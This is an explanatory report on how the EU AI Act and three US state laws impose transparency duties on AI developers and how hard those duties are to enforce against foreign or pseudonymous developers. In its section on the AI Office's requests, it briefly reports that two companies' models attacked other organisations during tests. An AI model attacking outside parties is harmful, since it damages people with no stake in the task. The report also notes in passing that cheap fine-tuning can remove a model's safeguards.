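# Enforcing transparency rules on AI developers outside a government's reach

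## What does it mean for an AI developer to be out of a government's reach?

AI transparency laws require developers to publish or report how they train, test and secure their models. Like any disclosure rule, these laws depend on a government being able to find developers and penalise those who don't comply. If someone in another country uploads a capable model to a public website under an untraceable username, people in the regulating country can download it the same day. The law may well cover whoever made the model, but the regulator can't identify or contact them.

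In this report, a developer is the person, group or company that trains a model or substantially modifies one. (EU law uses "provider" for whoever places a model on the market.) A developer is out of a government's reach when the government cannot in practice enforce a duty against it, whether because of where the developer is, because it owns nothing worth seizing, or because nobody knows who it is. A start-up in Singapore may therefore be out of the EU's reach but well within the reach of Singapore's government.

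### What the duties ask for

A transparency duty is a legal obligation to publish, report or hand over information about a model, its training, its risks or incidents involving it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer might, for example, disclose its training data, model architectures, safety and security measures, and how it makes decisions. Other duties begin only when something goes wrong. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

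Governments want this information because most of it exists only inside the developer's organisation. A regulator with a copy of a model can observe how it answers, but cannot easily tell from the answers what the developer trained the model on, what dangerous behaviour turned up in testing before release, or how well the developer guards its systems against theft. Without reports, officials learn about a risk only after it has done damage, if they learn about it at all. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, only a small number of regimes are beginning to turn practices for managing AI risk into legal requirements.

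### Making a rule and making someone obey it

Lawyers distinguish the power to make a rule that covers someone from the power to compel that person to follow it. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* calls these jurisdiction to prescribe and jurisdiction to enforce. The American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014) also includes the power to punish noncompliance in jurisdiction to enforce. Courts have a further power, to apply the law to a particular dispute, but someone still has to carry out a judgment against an absent developer.

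Traffic fines show the gap between the two powers. If a driver from Spain speeds on a French road, French law covers her, but collecting the fine is harder once she is home in Spain. About 40% of cross-border traffic offences in the EU go unpunished, according to the European Commission's *New rules for better cross-border enforcement of traffic laws* (2024). The Law Society of Ireland's *EU targets cross-border 'impunity' for bad drivers* (2023) dates that figure to 2019 and gives two causes: either the authorities did not identify the driver, or they did not enforce the payment. A 2016 evaluation cited by the European Commission found weaker enforcement. Authorities did not investigate around half of the detected offences by non-residents, and they failed to enforce around half of the penalties in the cases they did investigate. Those figures imply that no more than about a quarter of detected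 offences led to an enforced penalty.

The EU responded by increasing cooperation. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/3237* (2024), one member state can ask another to help identify a driver, deliver documents when the post fails, and help enforce the fine. The preamble also describes a loophole in which people who commit serious offences in cars rented in another member state escape because the rules differ and the authorities share too little information. These governments can already search one another's vehicle registers, and the offences happen on their own roads, whereas a model file has no equivalent of a number plate.

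A government is usually entitled to make rules about an AI developer's conduct even when that conduct takes place abroad. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, traces the governing principles to the 1927 *Lotus* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, which concerned a collision on the high seas between a French and a Turkish ship. A state may apply its law to events abroad if it has a sufficient connection to them, for example because conduct in another country has substantial effects in its own. European authorities have relied on such effects in antitrust cases against Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, though states disagree on exactly how far the principle extends. By the same reasoning, a government could claim an interest in a model that was trained elsewhere but is used by its own residents. Several governments could claim an interest in the same model, and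 Transnational Litigation Blog points out that customary international law has no rule for ranking competing claims.

A state's power to enforce its rules is much narrower. The court held that, unless a treaty or custom allows it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". An AI regulator therefore cannot send inspectors to a foreign developer's office or seize its servers there. It can act against people and property at home, or ask the other government for help. Even powerful states face this limit in criminal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2016) concludes that the United States may have jurisdiction over many crimes committed abroad, but faces many obstacles to enforcing it.

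### Compute, open weights and fine-tuning

The resources a developer needs to build a model affect how visible the developer is. The main one is compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Compute is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the size of a training run is the total number it uses. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A machine doing a trillion operations per second would take about three million years to do that many. Some legal duties apply only above a set amount of training compute, called a compute threshold.

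The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The developer cannot take back copies that people already hold, so an order to withdraw the model does not remove them. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, warns that others can also train the model further and remove its built-in safeguards. This further training on additional data, called fine-tuning, costs a small fraction of the original training, so someone who could never have paid for the original training can still become the developer of a modified version.

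### Four kinds of developer abroad

Rules are easiest to enforce against a foreign company that sells into the regulating country. The regulator knows who the company is and can threaten its income there, and the company may well have an office or a bank account in the country too. Having its headquarters on another continent therefore doesn't protect it much.

A foreign company with no staff or assets in a country can still have users there who download its model or visit its website. The country's regulator can write to the company and fine it, but the company may not pay unless a court or agency in its home country helps enforce the fine, or unless the company hopes to do business in the regulating country later.

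An out-of-reach developer can also be a named individual abroad, such as a researcher or hobbyist who publishes models under a real name. The regulator knows who the person is, but the person may have little money and no business to lose, and may live under a government that has no comparable law and sees no reason to enforce another country's. People travel and care about their reputations, so the regulator can still apply some pressure, but not enough to reliably get a technical report by a deadline.

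Pseudonymous individuals and groups with no legal entity are the hardest developers to reach. Enforcement fails before the question of collecting a fine arises, because the regulator cannot identify the developer. Even identifying one member of a group may not help much, because no company keeps the records or has the duty to disclose, and that member may know only part of how the model was made.

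A single statute can apply the same rules to all of these developers, but a government's options for enforcing it depend on the developer. Those options can change, for example when a hobbyist founds a company or a company closes its only local office.

### Scherer's account of 2016

Matthew Scherer, a practising attorney, took up the worry that AI developers may be out of a government's reach in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), when hardly any legislation dealt with AI specifically, apart from rules on driverless cars and drones in a few American states. He asked whether the ordinary tools of regulation, such as product licensing, oversight of research and liability for harm, could work on AI at all. He thought the way people develop AI was a bigger obstacle to regulating it in advance than many features of the technology itself.

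He was building on a remark by John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) was replying to Bill Joy, a former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who wanted humanity to give up the technologies that could lead to machines with general human-level intelligence ("strong AI"). McGinnis answered that nobody could verify such a ban. Building a nuclear bomb takes relatively few technologies and a great deal of infrastructure, whereas there might be many ways to build strong AI, and the research "can be done in a garage", by institutions no richer than colleges. A country would struggle to enforce a ban even against its own residents. A duty to report is far less demanding than a ban, but officials would still have to find the developers to enforce it.

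Scherer thought even the comparison with colleges overstated the resources a participant needs. He described AI research and development as discreet, diffuse, discrete and opaque. It is discreet because it needs little visible infrastructure. Anyone with a reasonably modern computer and an internet connection can contribute, from a dorm room or the lobby of a train station. It is diffuse because people working on the same component can be far apart and need not belong to the same organisation. His example was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code, to which users had made more than 18,000 changes by April 2015. On one day that month, nine users made nineteen changes. Some listed locations in Switzerland, France, the United States and India on their profiles, and others listed none. Contributors to such projects can be hard for an outsider to identify.

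"Discrete" refers to the components rather than the people. Developers can design the parts of a system in different places and years without conscious coordination, and whoever writes a library often can't know who will build on it. Finally, opacity means that a system's inner workings may stay secret and may resist reverse engineering. Scherer compared AI with the car. A car has about 30,000 parts, but designers, suppliers and mechanics all understand how the parts interact. With a complex AI system, consumers might miss a defect, and so might the firms that distribute the system or build it into their own products.

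The major hazards of the twentieth century were easier to find. Nuclear technology, mass-produced goods, industrial pollution and toxic substances all required expensive plants, equipment and labour, so most of these risks could come only from governments or large corporations. The people who ran a plant also usually had to be there. Regulators therefore had little trouble working out who was creating a danger and where.

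Scherer argued that participants in an AI project might live in several countries and have no legal ties to one another, in which case one country's rules for its own citizens might have little effect on the project. Large firms could also move their AI work offshore if they found the rules at home too intrusive, because the work needed relatively cheap infrastructure and little physical space. He expected many to do so because of the competitive advantages that advances in AI bring. In support, he cited the writer Vernor Vinge, who had argued that a country that forbids human-level AI merely ensures that someone else gets it first.

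To address opacity, he suggested a transparency duty. Legislatures could require the publication of the code and specifications of AI systems offered for commercial sale, or could reward openness with tax incentives and limits on liability. This may not work for the developers described above, because a government has to know whom to order to publish, and it may not be able to identify anyone when the work is discreet and diffuse. A requirement limited to systems offered for commercial sale would also exclude a model that its maker gives away.

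### Why the work might stay visible anyway

Scherer did not conclude that regulation was hopeless, because the trends he saw suggested that companies and governments would do the important AI development, even though people could also develop AI in garages. Google had paid $500 million for the British AI company DeepMind in January 2014, one of more than a dozen AI and robotics acquisitions it made in two years. IBM, Facebook and Microsoft also had large AI projects. Economies of scale and better access to money and skilled people gave large organisations a considerable advantage over individuals with personal computers, and he expected that advantage to last.

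He thought the argument was strongest if computing power turned out to be crucial to more sophisticated AI. For comparison, he used the human brain, which performs an estimated 10¹⁸ operations per second. The world's most powerful supercomputer in 2015 managed about 3.4 × 10¹⁶, roughly a thirtieth of that, and a typical laptop about 5 × 10¹⁰, or one twenty-millionth. Governments, state-owned enterprises, large research institutions and very large corporations operated most of the biggest machines. If that continued, national governments and large corporations might be the only ones able to build strong AI for many years, or their projects would at least start well ahead of everyone else's. The most significant advances would then come from organisations that regulators and courts can readily identify, much like those behind the reactors and chemical works of the previous century.

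He therefore proposed a certification system backed by liability. Makers and operators of certified systems would face limited liability for harm, while those of uncertified systems would face strict liability, meaning they would pay without any proof of fault. This incentive works only if a court can identify the defendant and the defendant has something to lose.

Economies of scale help with only part of the problem. They make developers conspicuous and so easier to identify, but a conspicuous company can still be based in a country whose government will not cooperate, and Scherer's own prediction about offshore work concerned large firms. The argument also assumes that building an advanced system is expensive. With an open-weight model, one organisation pays that cost, and others with far smaller budgets can then fine-tune the model.

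## Which transparency laws apply to individuals and to developers abroad?

A developer can avoid a transparency duty if the law exempts it or if no authority can make it comply. Legislators can narrow an exemption by amending the law, but an amendment does not help when officials cannot find the developer. The EU's AI Act covers individuals and foreign developers but exempts many of them from most of its duties. Laws in California, New York and Illinois apply only to developers who train models on the scale of the world's largest.

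### Who counts as a provider in the EU

The AI Act places its duties on the provider of a model. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) explains that Article 3(3) defines a provider as any individual, company, public authority or other body that develops or commissions a model and releases it on the market under its own name or brand, whether or not users pay. A hobbyist can therefore be a provider, and a foreign developer can too, because under Article 2(1) the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The definition of a provider leaves open whether an untraceable username counts as the developer's own name.

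A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act's definition contains no numerical threshold, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. The Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from text. That much compute is typical for training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The test is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition even if its training used 10²⁴ FLOP, while a model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP could still qualify if it is unusually versatile.

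The European Commission changed this threshold after a public consultation. Several of its earlier reference examples were models below 10²³ FLOP, which academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research. The Commission decided that these models did not represent what the Act should cover.

A provider's duties apply only if it places a model on the EU market or plans to, though some begin before the model's release. According to the European Commission, uploading a model for the first time to a public catalogue, hub or repository for direct download in the EU counts as placing it on the market. The provider is then the developer who uploads the model, not the site that hosts it. A developer can therefore come under the Act without an office, an employee or a paying customer in the EU.

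Amateurs may fall outside the Act, which defines making a model available on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The Commission's example of an upload makes no exception for hobbyists, but the Commission also wants each case assessed under the EU's general guidance on product rules. A student who posts a model out of curiosity could argue that this is not a commercial activity. That argument would be much weaker for a start-up that gives a model away to attract customers. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative answer.

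When several people or organisations develop a model for a collaborative, the European Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, though the provider might be the collaborative itself. If the group has no legal entity and no obvious coordinator, officials have to work out who owes the transparency duty before they can enforce it.

A foreign developer can also keep itself out of the Act's scope by supplying its model to a company outside the EU and clearly ruling out any distribution or use in the EU. If that company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the company becomes the provider and takes on the duty. The regulator has a better chance of reaching that company, since it has chosen to sell in the EU.

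### What a provider has to disclose

The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises the four duties in Article 53. A provider must keep technical documentation that covers the model's architecture, data, training and testing, and must hand it over on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these rules. It must give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training.

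A provider based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm inside the EU, before it places the model on the market. *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* lets the AI Office address the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it. This gives the regulator a contact inside the EU, but a foreign developer that ignores its other duties can also ignore the duty to appoint a representative. The representative must end the arrangement if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, and must immediately tell the AI Office why. The AI Office is then warned of a possible breach but loses its contact inside the EU just as a dispute begins.

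The Act imposes stricter duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the models and the hardware that holds them. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets different reporting deadlines for different harms. A comparison of AI laws by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's parameters, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

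This system depends on developers identifying themselves. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10²⁵ threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training is complete. The provider can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but the Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider, and the duties still apply while officials consider the argument.

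These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a person with no turnover could in theory be fined millions of euros. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

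### The open-source exemptions

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative. All of them must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the training summary. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

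Under the European Commission's criteria, a model qualifies for the open-source exemption only if the developer publishes its parameters and information about its architecture and use, and the licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires a separate agreement once a product exceeds a certain number of users. A hobbyist who forbids commercial use could therefore face more EU paperwork than one who permits it. The licence may, however, restrict uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate.

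The developer also must not make money from access to the model. Charging for access counts as making money from it, and so does offering the model only on a website that shows visitors paid advertising. Optional paid support does not count if people can use the model freely without it. Osborne points to a passage in the Act's preamble under which putting a model in an open repository does not in itself count as making money from it.

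The exemption removes the duty that was meant to give the regulator a local contact for developers outside the EU's reach. An anonymous group abroad can lawfully release an open model below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold without appointing a representative in the EU. The group must still provide a copyright policy and a training summary, but if it publishes neither, the AI Office may have no one to contact.

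### When modifying a model makes someone a provider

Many individuals modify existing models instead of training one from scratch. The European Commission regards someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

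The threshold is a fraction because the compute needed to modify a model typically grows with its number of parameters. A fixed threshold would cover minor changes to large models and exclude major changes to small ones. A person who exceeds the threshold has to document only the modification, including any new training data, unless the original is a model with systemic risk. In that case, the modified model is also treated as a model with systemic risk, and the Article 55 duties apply to it. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

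If the person modifying a model cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original used, the European Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model. This can be far stricter than the ordinary test. Suppose someone spends 10²³ FLOP modifying a model whose original training used 3.3 × 10²⁴. She is not a provider if she knows the original figure, because she is well below the ordinary limit of 1.1 × 10²⁴. But if she cannot know or estimate that figure, she exceeds the substitute limit of 3.3 × 10²² and probably is a provider. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore create duties for people who build on its model.

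The 10²³ and one-third tests appear to remain in force. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, left the 10²⁵ threshold unchanged. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 51* still links to the guidelines. The Commission can revise the guidelines as technology changes, without new legislation.

### The American state laws

According to METR, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thousand times its threshold for general-purpose models.

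Most of the duties apply only to large developers, meaning those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks and secure their models. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises those assessments. In California, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of AI, normally every quarter. A developer over the compute line but under the revenue line still has to report critical safety incidents and protect employees who report dangers.

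SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the other two laws take effect on 1 January 2027. New York and Illinois shorten the usual deadline for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 72 hours. From 2028, Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe.

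Whether these laws cover individuals is less clear than in the EU. METR describes the targets of all three laws as companies and does not address whether a private individual could count as a developer. The question matters little for now, because the revenue condition exempts practically every individual from most of the duties. The remaining duties would apply only to a person whose training runs matched the largest in the world.

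A foreign company could plausibly be that large, so its link to the state matters more. Illinois has the most explicit rule, which bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without an up-to-date disclosure statement on file. The duty therefore depends on where the model operates, not on where the developer has its headquarters. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of any developer to which the rule applies. Fines for breaching the main duties can be higher, up to $1 million per violation in California.

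California's whistleblower protections cover employees based in the state, so they do little for the staff of a laboratory that employs nobody there. METR gives no territorial condition for California's other duties or for New York's, so its comparison does not settle whether those duties apply to a foreign laboratory with no business in either state.

### Three developers under these laws

Three hypothetical developers show how the thresholds work in practice. The first is a pseudonymous person who fine-tunes an existing model. The second is an informal group that trains its own language model, using as much compute as a real group has already used. The third is a foreign laboratory with a much larger language model. All three put their models online for anyone in the EU or the United States to download.

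The pseudonymous person starts with a model trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uses 10²¹ FLOP to fine-tune it, or 0.03% of the original compute. She would need 1,100 times as much to meet the one-third test. Even if she could not find out the original figure, her compute would be 33 times smaller than the substitute limit. She is therefore not a provider on the Commission's indicative test, so her anonymity does not affect her duties. The American laws do not apply to her either, because even if a state counted all the original model's compute as hers, the total would be only about 3% of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold.

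The group trains its model with 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly five times the EU's threshold for general-purpose models and about a twentieth of its threshold for systemic risk. If the release counts as a commercial activity, the group or its coordinator is a provider. If the model has a suitable open-source licence, the provider needs only the copyright policy and the training summary. If the licence is more restrictive, the provider must meet all four duties in Article 53 and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative. The group has used less than 0.5% of the compute that would bring it under the American laws.

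The laboratory trains its model with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It must therefore meet every obligation in Articles 53, 54 and 55, even if it releases the model under an open-source licence. The training compute is less than half the American threshold, so this model does not bring the laboratory under any of the three state laws, regardless of the laboratory's revenue.

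| Developer | Training compute | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois | What stands in the way of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous person who fine-tunes a model | 10²¹ FLOP, added to a model of 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Not a provider; no duties | Not covered | The law exempts her |
| Informal group, open-source licence | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Copyright policy and training summary | Not covered | Exemption from most EU duties; the rest are hard to enforce |
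| Informal group, restrictive licence | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | All of Article 53, plus a representative if outside the EU | Not covered | Hard to enforce if nobody can identify the members |
| Foreign laboratory | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Articles 53, 54 and 55 | Not covered | In the EU, enforcement abroad; in the three states, the compute threshold |

The results for the group depend on its release being a commercial activity. If a court decided it was not, the group, like the pseudonymous person, would have no transparency obligations.

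Better enforcement of the American laws would change nothing for these developers, because those laws place no duties on them. In the EU, better enforcement would matter most for the laboratory, which must provide the most information. The AI Office also has a better chance of enforcing the rules against a laboratory than against the group, since a laboratory is easier to identify and may want to do business in Europe.

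### Why the laws spare small developers

The EU's legislators gave two reasons for the open-source exemptions, both in the Act's preamble. Open models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. They are also already fairly transparent, because anyone can inspect their parameters and read about their architecture and use. On this view, requiring more documents from their developers would add work for little benefit.

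The one-third test is meant to limit the burden on businesses. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, for *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, and that those who make only a small modification "should not be unduly burdened". The Commission also wanted a test that was easy to check, because many people have to work out whether the rules apply to them.

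The American thresholds probably reflect a judgement about which models are most dangerous. All three laws target catastrophes, which METR summarises as the death or injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. If only the most capable models can contribute to harm on that scale, and if capability depends mainly on compute, a high threshold covers the dangerous models and exempts the rest. A developer with $500 million in revenue can also afford the paperwork.

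### The case against the exemptions

A model's parameters don't show what the developer found in testing, and open-source developers are allowed to skip the documentation that includes those results. This weakens the argument that open models are already transparent. The European Commission accepts a similar point about training data, and still requires a summary of it because an open release does not necessarily reveal much about that data.

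Compute is also a poor guide to what a modification does. Someone can remove a model's built-in safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning, and the result may be more dangerous than a model that someone else adapted to a new language using a hundred times as much compute. The one-third test treats neither person as a provider if both stay below the limit. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, but says it is the most suitable measure now available.

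The rules for counting compute leave another gap. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, which gives it some of the larger model's abilities at much lower cost. The European Commission does not require developers to count the compute that went into the larger model. A distilled model can therefore stay under a threshold that a similarly capable model trained from scratch would cross.

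Developers also estimate their own compute, and the Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), summarising an open letter from three civil society organisations and their supporters, notes that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The letter urges the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. A developer who under-reports compute can appear exempt from a duty, and an official who has only the finished model may find it hard to disprove the reported figure.

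France and Germany pushed to exempt more developers by raising the threshold for systemic risk, which would ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that the number of models over the threshold rose from eight in August 2024 (Hugging Face, 2024, *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act*) to 25 by the following February (Osborne). In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months and found that the Commission had not committed to changing it (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

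A higher threshold would let the AI Office concentrate on the most advanced models, but it would also relieve developers like the foreign laboratory of some obligations. If the EU adopted the American figure of 10²⁶ FLOP, the laboratory's model would no longer be automatically presumed to pose systemic risk. Unless the Commission designated the model individually, the laboratory could release it under an open-source licence with only a copyright policy and a training summary, and would not need a representative in the EU.

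If the exemptions were removed, the people most likely to comply would be hobbyists and researchers who publish under their real names. Those who hide their identity could ignore the new duty as easily as they ignore the present rules. A general duty on everyone who fine-tunes a model would therefore produce a lot of paperwork from harmless projects and little information about the ones that worry regulators. It seems easier to justify a narrower change, in which the Commission would announce that removing the safeguards of a highly capable model makes someone a provider, however little compute it takes. The Commission could do this because the one-third test is only indicative, and the underlying question is whether a modification significantly changes the model. This would close the exemption for the most dangerous modifications, though the AI Office would still have to find out who had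 made them.

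## What happens when a regulator pursues a developer in another country?

A regulator that wants information from a developer abroad must identify the developer, serve notice (deliver its demand in a way the law recognises), obtain the information, impose a penalty if the developer refuses, and collect that penalty. Once the regulator has the developer's name and address, it can send a demand and announce a fine from its own offices. Collecting the fine is harder, because the developer must have property in the regulator's country or a foreign court must help.

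The EU began this process with AI developers in August 2026 and had not established a breach by mid-October. The best evidence about the later steps therefore comes from disputes over face recognition, an internet forum and cryptocurrency software.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent two sets of requests. According to Mondaq, it used one set to ask about safety and security, including how providers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, whether independent outsiders evaluate the models, and how providers monitor them after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance. These companies had to supply the summaries and explain how they follow EU copyright rules. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, adds that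 those with systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about their Article 55 duties.

Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August. The AI Office more likely sent them on the earlier date, since Mätzler's firm was dealing with the office on behalf of providers. 29 August was a Saturday, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, posted about the AI Act's enforcement on LinkedIn that weekend. Mondaq may have mistaken the date of the announcement for the date of the letters.

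The requests were binding, even though they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 91*, the provider of a model or its representative "shall supply the information requested", and the European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for failing to comply. The letter only has to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so a recipient might not realise that the Commission can also fine a provider for not answering. Mondaq explains that the rule is different when the AI Office supervises an AI system rather than a model, and that the provider then has no obligation to answer a simple request.

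On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, but did not name them or their countries. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later named two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests that summer. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that Chinese companies also received requests, but did not name them or give a source.

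Arab48 reported that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies. That is a good sign for the first three steps, at least for companies. But the Commission had chosen recipients it could identify and contact, and nobody has disclosed whether the Chinese companies replied or how complete any of the answers were.

In March 2026, five months before the Commission could fine anyone, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found no training data summaries from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI. They reviewed five summaries from other developers, mostly open-source, and judged that four met the Act's standard. The best came from the Swiss project behind the Apertus model, and the only failure was Microsoft's, for its Phi model. Some of the missing summaries may not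 have been due yet, because developers have until 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025. Even so, being well within the EU's reach had not led these large companies to publish summaries before the Commission could fine them, although small teams with little to fear from a fine had done so.

### From a request to a fine

Before requesting information from a provider, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with it. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, list the information required and set a deadline. A lawyer can answer for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for errors. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model, order changes or restrict the model's availability in the EU.

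A provider with no legal personality must reply through whoever the law or its own statutes authorise to represent it. An association with statutes and a chair can do this, but a group that met on a chat server may have no statutes and no authorised representative. In that case, Article 91 does not specify which member has to reply.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for imposing a fine. The European Commission opens proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider gets at least 21 days to respond in writing, in an official EU language and in no more than 50 pages, and can ask to see the Commission's file. The Commission may then impose a fine if it finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

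A developer that ignored all this could still be fined, since the Commission need not consider anything that arrives after the deadline. In urgent cases, such as when it sees a risk of serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can act even before opening proceedings and keep a model off the market on the basis of an apparent breach.

The maximum fine is never less than €15 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of its turnover. The Commission must keep each fine proportionate, so a small developer would probably face far less than the maximum.

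The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. For a continuing breach, the five years begin only when the breach ends, so a developer who never publishes a required training summary may remain liable indefinitely. Each formal request restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years in total, not counting time in court. That gives investigators a long time to identify an anonymous developer.

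Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it. Each attempt to enforce payment, whether by the Commission or by a member state acting at its request, restarts this period. The regulation contains no procedure for collecting from a developer whose property is all outside the EU.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is an American company whose software lets police and security agencies match a photograph of a face against images from public websites. In 2023 the company said its database held more than 30 billion images. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office fined it £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it held. The Italian, Greek and French data-protection authorities each fined it €20 million the same year, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. None of the four EU authorities has announced that Clearview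 paid.

In the UK, the dispute has been about whether the law applies to Clearview. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* reports that the First-tier Tribunal ruled for the company in October 2023, finding that the UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not cover it. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in 2025, concluding that capturing and organising the images amounted to monitoring people's behaviour.

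Clearview appealed again. Crane (2026), in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*, describes the case as a test of how far the GDPR extends beyond a country's borders. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, gives the hearing dates as 19 to 21 October 2026. The company argues that the law covers only organisations that monitor people themselves, and that its customers' possible misuse of the tool in Britain does not bring it under the ICO's authority. Its lawyer said all 236 of its clients are law enforcement, military or national security bodies. Privacy International, a campaign group that joined the case, replied that serving foreign police does not exempt a company from the law.

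Four years after imposing the fine, the ICO was still arguing about whether it had the power to do so, and had not reached the question of how to collect. A company that contests a regulator's jurisdiction can delay payment for years. An AI developer may release several generations of models in four years, and a report on the first would then be of little use to a regulator worried about current risks.

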